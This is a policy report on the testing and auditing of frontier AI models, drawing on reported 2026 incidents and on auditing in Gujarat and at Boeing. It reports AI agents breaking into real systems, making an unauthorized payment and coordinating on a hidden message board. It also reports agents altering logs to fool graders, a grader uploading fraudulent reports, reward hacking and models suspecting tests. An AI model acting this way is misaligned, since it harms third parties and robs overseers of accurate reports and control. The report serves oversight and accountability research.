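A tester can have good access and still be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR discloses in the report that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster.

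METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms are better than simply giving Anthropic a right to approve the report, because Anthropic could not make METR's assessment look more favourable by silently deleting the grounds for a criticism. But other researchers cannot check METR's reasoning without the missing evidence. They have to trust METR much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic, though METR has less reason to mislead them.

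The terms for ordinary tests before release give the developer more influence. According to METR's November 2026 summary of its work on Mythos 5.2, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. METR could presumably have refused to approve a text it thought misleading, but readers cannot tell which words Anthropic changed.

METR deserves credit for disclosing these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies usually give access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. When an outside report does not explain the terms of the tester's access, a reader cannot tell whether the tester found nothing alarming or found something it could not publish.

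### Accidents during outside tests

Testing dangerous models is dangerous, and giving them to more testers creates more chances for an accident. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, to give the model the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

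UK AISI published a report on the incident on August 4 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The four incidents Anthropic disclosed also happened in tests that an outside partner had built, because someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet.

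These accidents weaken the argument that independence alone makes a tester trustworthy. An outside tester needs security as good as the developer's, which a small nonprofit may struggle to afford. The accidents are a weaker reason to leave testing to the companies, since OpenAI's internal tests led to the attack on Hugging Face. UK AISI also published its own failure, as supporters of public testing would hope.

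### When a model suspects a test

Even independent testers face the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model would misbehave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses the broader problem of monitoring such models.

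The figure means the institute had very few cases in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test. Good behaviour in the other cases is weak evidence of how the model would act if it thought nobody was checking. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would probably suspect those too.

But the model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure of it, and the figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour or would behave badly elsewhere. The figure would be more informative next to the rate at which the model considers this possibility during ordinary work. If that rate were almost as high, the model's behaviour in tests might be a reasonable guide to its behaviour there.

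The finding also matters less for tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did break into Zero Energy, whatever it believed about its situation. Awareness is a greater problem when a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, because it might have failed on purpose.

Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice. This is closer to measuring a change in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the records met Anthropic's standard for such cases, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests that measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree. The post's main complaint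 is that Anthropic barely estimated how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the company's favourable results.

Experts can study the same incident and still disagree about what it shows. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested after the institute's accident, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. The newer models should also be safer in real use if training made the difference, but they might not be if they behaved better because they recognized the test.

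Embedded evaluators can get around the problem by studying records of the work that models do inside the company every day, where a model may have less reason to suspect a test. But they would need to understand those records, and this is becoming harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving model, often by reading its actions and written reasoning. In UK AISI's pre-release tests, many of these properties were getting weaker, some faster than the researchers had expected.

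## Do companies' own tests find dangers, and do companies report them?

Defenders of company testing assume that a developer will notice when its model is dangerous and tell the people who need to know. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far on both points. It helps to consider detection, honesty and speed separately, because a company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it announced the break-in the day after it found out.

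### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The company had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from each other. By the end of May, some agents had got around both restrictions and were leaving each other messages inside a software tool on OpenAI's network.

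OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the software tool. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or what it meant.

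The agents had a new board running by July 8. From July 11 to 13, hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained login details and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own network, and on July 20 it learned that the intruder was its own model.

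Supporters of company testing say that developers can catch problems early because they watch their models during training. OpenAI's staff saw this problem about six weeks before the breach, but the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. The case supports having people inside the company watch for danger, as long as someone makes sure the company acts on what they see. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to check whether staff pass on and review alerts properly.

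OpenAI was already running AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning on much of its training, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident, so the monitors might do worse against a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some of its training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run.

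These monitors work only if a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the July agents put a lot of work into altering the logs of their own actions to fool the program that scored the test. As models get better at altering logs, a developer that searches them for misconduct may find less of it.

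Undetected misconduct can also teach a model to misbehave again. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead, and the scoring system rewarded it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes this as part of a wider finding that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have made the model behind the Hugging Face attack more inclined to use similar methods.

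### What the companies found when they searched their records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23, and the company stopped all its hacking tests that day. By July 24 it had found the three break-ins it reported that month, the earliest from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

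In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its real data. During the attack, the model identified the company as real and continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software online, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told Claude that the test had no internet connection. That reasonably describes how the incidents began, but it fits Opus 4.7's later conduct less well.

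Anthropic found the evidence within two days of starting to look, but it had been in the company's files for up to three months. The company acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran would have revealed the problem sooner. Its first search also missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later while gathering records for METR.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests and found several faulty set-ups that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

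In October, a further report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered milder behaviour in tests and in the company's everyday use of Claude. It describes four kinds of case, in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or payment, or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also ended live web access for its internal evaluations.

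Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its models by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

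In 2026, companies' tests were much better at measuring what models could do than at detecting what they were doing during the tests. The problem extended beyond two companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Meta and British government researchers among those whose hacking tests led models to break into other organisations' networks.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such behaviour "and they still can't do it". If he is right, the argument that companies will test well because harm is bad for business has a limit, because a company may badly want to prevent a failure without knowing how.

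### When models help run the tests

Developers use AI models to score tests and to watch other models, which gives a misbehaving model a chance to affect the results. When OpenAI's agent took the hospital data, the model grading its work marked some of the responses as correct. In a case from October 6, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation. Case studies by Anthropic's alignment researchers include an agent that mislabelled a transcript and another that altered records.

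Suppose Heron's developer uses an AI model to score the test in which Heron broke into fourteen of twenty simulated networks. If the grader wrongly marks five of those break-ins as failures, the developer will count nine and publish that number in good faith. An outside auditor who checked only whether the published number matched the developer's count would also miss the error.

These cases are a good reason for people, or models from another developer, to check a sample of any test that a model has helped to score, although none of them shows that a bad grade has ended up in a system card. OpenAI disclosed both of its grading failures itself. Forlini reports that the company says it has since improved how it grades models' alignment.

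### How long the news took

The dates below, all in 2026, let readers compare the delays in reporting. Dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are in Australian time.

| Case | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 21 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
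| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, by the prime minister |
| Break-ins at three organisations during hacking tests (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported quickly once it knew, but it had less choice than usual because the victim had already announced the attack and was investigating it.

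The Medicare case was much slower. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

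Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

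Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He called the breach "unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

Detection may account for more than half of those 97 days, and a legal reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened that part. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew of a way into a government system and the system's owner did not, so someone else could have found and used the same flaw. OpenAI had a huge number of records to review and may have wanted to confirm what had happened, but it could have sent a short warning first. Anthropic notified the organisations in its July cases three days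 after identifying the incidents, and published three days after that.

The cases in Anthropic's October report were less serious, and the company judged that they had "minimal real-world impact". But when a model submits a sensitive form to a real website, the organisation that receives the form can judge better than Anthropic whether it wasted anyone's time. It may not know to look until Anthropic tells it.

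One sign of improvement is that OpenAI's case involving the fraudulent grader reports happened on October 6 and was public by October 16. This could mean the company's wider monitoring is working, though a single case may just have been easy to spot.

### What companies leave out

OpenAI has published a good deal that it could have hidden. In its technical report on Hugging Face, it admits that staff missed early warnings and that agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer who often criticises the companies, credited OpenAI on another occasion with pausing internal use of a model to build new safeguards and with describing the problem in detail.

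OpenAI also did not disclose that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks before outside researchers published the story in September. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared, and added that "it's past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

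OpenAI had a point, because a list of every minor misdeed could bury the serious ones. But nobody outside the company could check how similar the incidents were. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers soon found signs of the agents on at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. The people who run such sites have an interest in knowing what happened there, even if a company has already described many similar cases.

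On September 16, OpenAI published six new reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will decide which cases to report and what each report will contain. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. This process could help with the kind of failure that preceded the Hugging Face breach, when one team's observations did not reach the people leading the response. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases qualify and can change the rules.

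OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged that their first accounts of the summer's incidents were incomplete, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI's agents had also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service. Corrections are normal in an honest investigation, and a company that waited until it knew everything would report too late. But they are a reason to treat a company's first account as a minimum of what happened.

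OpenAI also limited what outsiders could investigate. It asked METR and Redwood to examine events from July 7 to 13, which covers the attack but not the missed warnings of May and June. What happened in those months is the best evidence on whether OpenAI's internal oversight worked, and the public has only the company's account of it. That account is more believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, but it may leave out something worse. Forlini notes that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, which could help explain their behaviour.

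### Grades for safety frameworks

A safety framework should let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this was possible. In December 2025 the team, from the AI risk-management ratings organisation SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

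Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | 39% |
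| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The grades also cover only what companies wrote down, so they don't measure how careful a company's staff are or whether it follows its own framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published newer versions of their frameworks, so some scores may be out of date.

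The weaknesses Stelling and colleagues found are still relevant to the events of 2026. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified. A fixed list of tests could miss, for example, hundreds of agents organising themselves through a secret message board. The frameworks were also weak on preventing a loss of control over AI systems, where companies tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

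Vague wording makes it hard to hold a company to its framework. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. If Heron's framework promises to delay a release "as appropriate", nobody can show that releasing it on schedule broke the promise.

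A good score is also a poor predictor of whether a company will notice trouble. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, but the company took about three months to find the first of its summer incidents, and did so only after a rival's announcement.

### Why a longer list of failures is hard to interpret

System cards differ in how much information they include about misconduct. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI agent searched public documents and found 24 incidents described in enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in METR's early 2026 assessment shared two more anonymously.

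Anthropic's count is seven times OpenAI's, and every other developer's is zero. The gap probably reflects Anthropic's system cards describing more incidents in more detail, rather than its agents behaving worse. METR adds that public descriptions often contain so little information that the incidents are hard to grade. Ranking companies by the number of failures they publish would therefore punish the more open ones and give them a reason to publish less.

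The number of published failures is the result of multiplying four quantities:

published failures = runs × share that go wrong × share of those the company detects × share of those it publishes

Two hypothetical companies each run a million tests. The first company's models misbehave in 50 runs, of which it detects 40 and publishes 30. The second company's models misbehave in 400 runs, of which it also detects 40 but publishes only 10. The first company publishes three times as many cases, although its models misbehave one-eighth as often.

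The same problem affects comparisons over time. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it will probably detect a larger share of misconduct than it did in May. Its list could therefore grow even if its models' behaviour improves.

Other evidence could help to show whether a company reports more problems because it is more candid or because its models misbehave more. The most direct way to compare how often models misbehave is for an outsider to give them all the same test, as UK AISI did with its hacking puzzles. The result does not depend on what any company chooses to disclose, although a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

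Companies could also publish how many runs they searched and how they chose them, as Anthropic did in July. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's 19 cases came from a much larger and more varied set of records, and the company has not claimed that they are all it found, so dividing 19 by the number of runs would not give a comparable rate.

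An evaluator could measure how much misconduct a company's monitors catch by planting examples in its records without telling the staff who run the monitors. If the monitors caught 60 of 100 planted examples, the company would probably be missing a good deal of real misconduct too. The planted examples would have to resemble what models actually do, and novel kinds of misconduct would be the hardest to imitate.

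An outside evaluator embedded in a company could measure how fully it reports incidents by comparing its internal list with its public one. Without that access, outsiders can make a rougher estimate from the incidents they find themselves. If independent researchers found ten incidents and the company had already published eight of them, it would probably be detecting and publishing around 80% of incidents of that kind.

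By this measure OpenAI did badly in early September, when researchers exposed activity on DseWiki that the company had known about but not made public. But outside researchers can find only misconduct that leaves public traces, and they are likely to look hardest at companies already in the news. Developers that have disclosed little may have attracted less attention, so a lack of outside discoveries about them is weak evidence that their models behave well.

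## Does it matter who pays and chooses the tester? Evidence from other industries

Under the September accord, each developer chooses and pays its own outside auditor. Frontier AI auditing is too new to show how much this distorts the results. Other industries have longer records, and economists ran a large randomised trial in one of them.

### What an auditor gains from leniency

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who reports bad news, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Leniency can also cut the auditor's costs, since an auditor who has already decided on the answer can skip some of the work.

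In a simple model, an auditor who cares only about money will write a lenient report when:

business lost by honesty + cost of the work skipped > chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose an auditor would lose $100,000 of future business by reporting honestly and could save $20,000 by skipping work, so leniency is worth $120,000. If a lenient auditor has a 10% chance of being caught and would then lose $500,000, the expected penalty is $50,000, and leniency is more profitable. At a 30% chance, the expected penalty rises to $150,000, which is more than the auditor gains from leniency.

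The model also shows why higher fees alone may achieve little. A well-paid auditor has more to lose, but this deters false reports only if someone might detect them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

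An auditor paid by the company it audits still has a reason to be accurate, because a report from an auditor known for accuracy is worth more to that company. But evidence from credit ratings suggests that this incentive is not always strong enough. Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

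Some psychologists doubt that money is the main problem. They argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial even if they try. If they are right, penalties and bonuses would do little to make auditors more accurate.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of many of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the usual system, the factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The firm sends its report to the factory and the state's pollution board.

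A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to try a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random for the new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

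- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

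Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at some plants under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had reported 7% of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made the plants appear to comply without seeming suspiciously clean.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
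|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some auditors still skewed their readings. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

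The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed plants' behavior only where the board was likely to punish them.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. Part of the estimated fall in pollution came from extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the high readings were real, but the size of the effect depends on those readings.

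### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial cannot show whether changing who pays matters by itself, because every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms. The sample was too small to test each reform separately.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus improved accuracy. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. But the researchers introduced the bonus at all these plants at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat checks helped too. Under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately afterward.

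Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some of their audits were rechecked. Without the rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment from the factory.

The trial rules out that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and those firms reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others. This also counts against the view that auditors cannot overcome their bias, although random assignment may have weakened their ties to clients as well as changing their incentives.

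Gujarat kept most of the package. In January 2015, the board introduced random allocation of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need a pooled fund so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

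### Boeing employees as the regulator's inspectors

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the regulator's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design, but it has delegated parts of this work for more than 50 years. It does so because manufacturers know their products best and the agency has too few engineers to check everything. Defenders of company testing make the same two points about AI.

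Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the most detailed public account of how this system failed, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, a company can appoint employees to inspect and approve its work on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these representatives, and its managers handled much of their contact with the FAA. Under the earlier system, representatives dealt with the agency directly.

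The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety, but it did not stick to this with the 737 MAX. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 approval tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents that the FAA had at first kept for itself. These covered MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

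MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The committee found that some Boeing representatives had raised important problems within the company but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA office that oversaw all 1,500 representatives had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

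An audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, supports much of this account. It found that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but that Boeing's programme did not ensure its representatives were independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Who paid the inspectors does not fully explain the crashes. The FAA was short of engineers, and its specialists did not know enough about the software. The committee also found cases in which senior FAA managers overruled their own experts to support Boeing's business interests. The government paid those managers, but that did not make them independent of Boeing.

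### What Congress changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the act made it unlawful to put undue pressure on a manufacturer's representatives or to give them conflicting duties. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The act also required the FAA to appoint safety advisers to improve its communication with the representatives, and ordered an independent review of Boeing's programme.

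Two further changes gave the FAA more say over delegation. The U.S. Code now sets out a process for approving representatives whom manufacturers select in or after January 2022. According to the legal notes on CustomsMobile, Congress also removed an instruction to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual.

Congress tried to protect Boeing's representatives from their employer and improve their contact with the regulator, but Boeing still employed and paid them. This reform was much milder than Gujarat's, and no trial has measured its effect.

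### A favourable case for self-inspection

The best recent evidence for delegation also comes from Boeing, at a later stage of production. After the FAA approves a design, each aircraft still needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems.

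From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. FAA (2026) reported that its findings on production quality and Boeing's had been comparable over eight months. The FAA returned the job to Boeing from July 20, 2026, so its inspectors could spend more time in the factories, where they can find faults before a plane is finished.

The comparison was close to fair because both teams inspected the same kinds of aircraft from the same production system over the same months. If Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient, the two teams' results should have differed noticeably. The similar results are good evidence that a company's own staff can do some checks as well as a regulator's.

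The comparison is weaker evidence of how company inspectors behave when nobody is comparing their findings, because Boeing knew that it had to match the FAA's findings to win back its authority. The announcement also gives no count of the faults each side found, and both could have missed the same ones. In January 2024, when the FAA was still issuing all the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, a panel blew off one of these planes in flight. The FAA then limited Boeing's production of the model to 38 a month, a cap that had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

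Supporters of delegation can also point to a much longer record, which shows that extensive self-checking is compatible with very safe flying. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had only one passenger death.

But pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to that record, so it cannot show how much delegation helped or hurt. The figure also leaves out the deaths in the 737 MAX crashes, because the airlines involved were Indonesian and Ethiopian. The House committee argued that years of success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

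### Which AI tests resemble an aircraft's final inspection?

Boeing's inspectors matched the FAA's on a routine check of aircraft whose design the agency had already approved. Delegation worked much worse for new software whose dangers the regulator did not understand. According to the Airways report, the 2026 decision did not give Boeing back the job of approving the 737 MAX and 787 designs.

Some AI tests resemble the routine check. After a small update to a model, the developer might rerun a fixed set of jailbreaks to see whether the safeguards still work. Its own staff could run the test, and an outside tester could repeat it occasionally, as the FAA did.

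Testing a new frontier model for abilities that no earlier model had is more like approving MCAS. The developer's staff know the most about the model, but they may share assumptions that hide a problem. Outside testers are most useful in these cases, and their lack of staff and access does the most harm here.

AI products also change faster than aircraft. A developer may release several models a year, so the first model tested could be obsolete before eight months of comparisons ended. If a company's testers did well on one model, that would be weaker evidence that they would do well on the next, particularly if it had new abilities.

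### Five companies and few auditors

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign to hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has about five leading American developers and only a few assessors with the right skills. Many of these assessors specialise, so random assignment could send one to test for dangers outside its field.

Random assignment is not essential, however, because its main purpose was to stop the factory from choosing its auditor. A public body could match assessors to developers by expertise and rotate them every few years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and frontier AI is probably one such field.

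Having so few clients could make an AI auditor more dependent on each one. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team would lose about a fifteenth of its work if one client left. An AI auditor with two developers as clients would lose half. But skilled AI testers are scarce, so a tester who lost a client for being honest might easily find other work. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

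A central fund could pay AI auditors, as the pool paid Gujarat's. Even then, an AI developer could influence an audit by shortening the visit or restricting what the auditor saw. The factories largely lacked this power because an environmental auditor needs to reach a chimney or a drain, while an AI auditor may need models, records, staff interviews and a lot of computing power. Reforming payment would therefore achieve little unless the rules also guaranteed access.

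### Repeat checks without a pass mark

Repeat checks could work well in AI. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model and the test set-up, because a later version might give different results even if the first tester reported honestly. The second tester would also need to use the same limits on time and computing power.

Suppose Heron, the invented model, breaks into fourteen of twenty simulated networks, but the auditor reports nine. A second tester reruns Heron on four of the twenty networks, chosen at random, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. If Heron performs the same way each time, the second tester has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the five networks that the auditor misreported. Real models vary from run to run, so a single mismatch might not mean the auditor misreported the result, and the tester would need several runs on each network to be confident.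 With so few developers, a regulator could repeat much more than 20% of the important tests.

It would be harder to check the auditor's judgement. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, so a reading was either within it or not. There is no comparable limit on how many networks a model may break into. An auditor could report all fourteen break-ins accurately and still call the risk "manageable", and rerunning the tests could not prove that judgement wrong.

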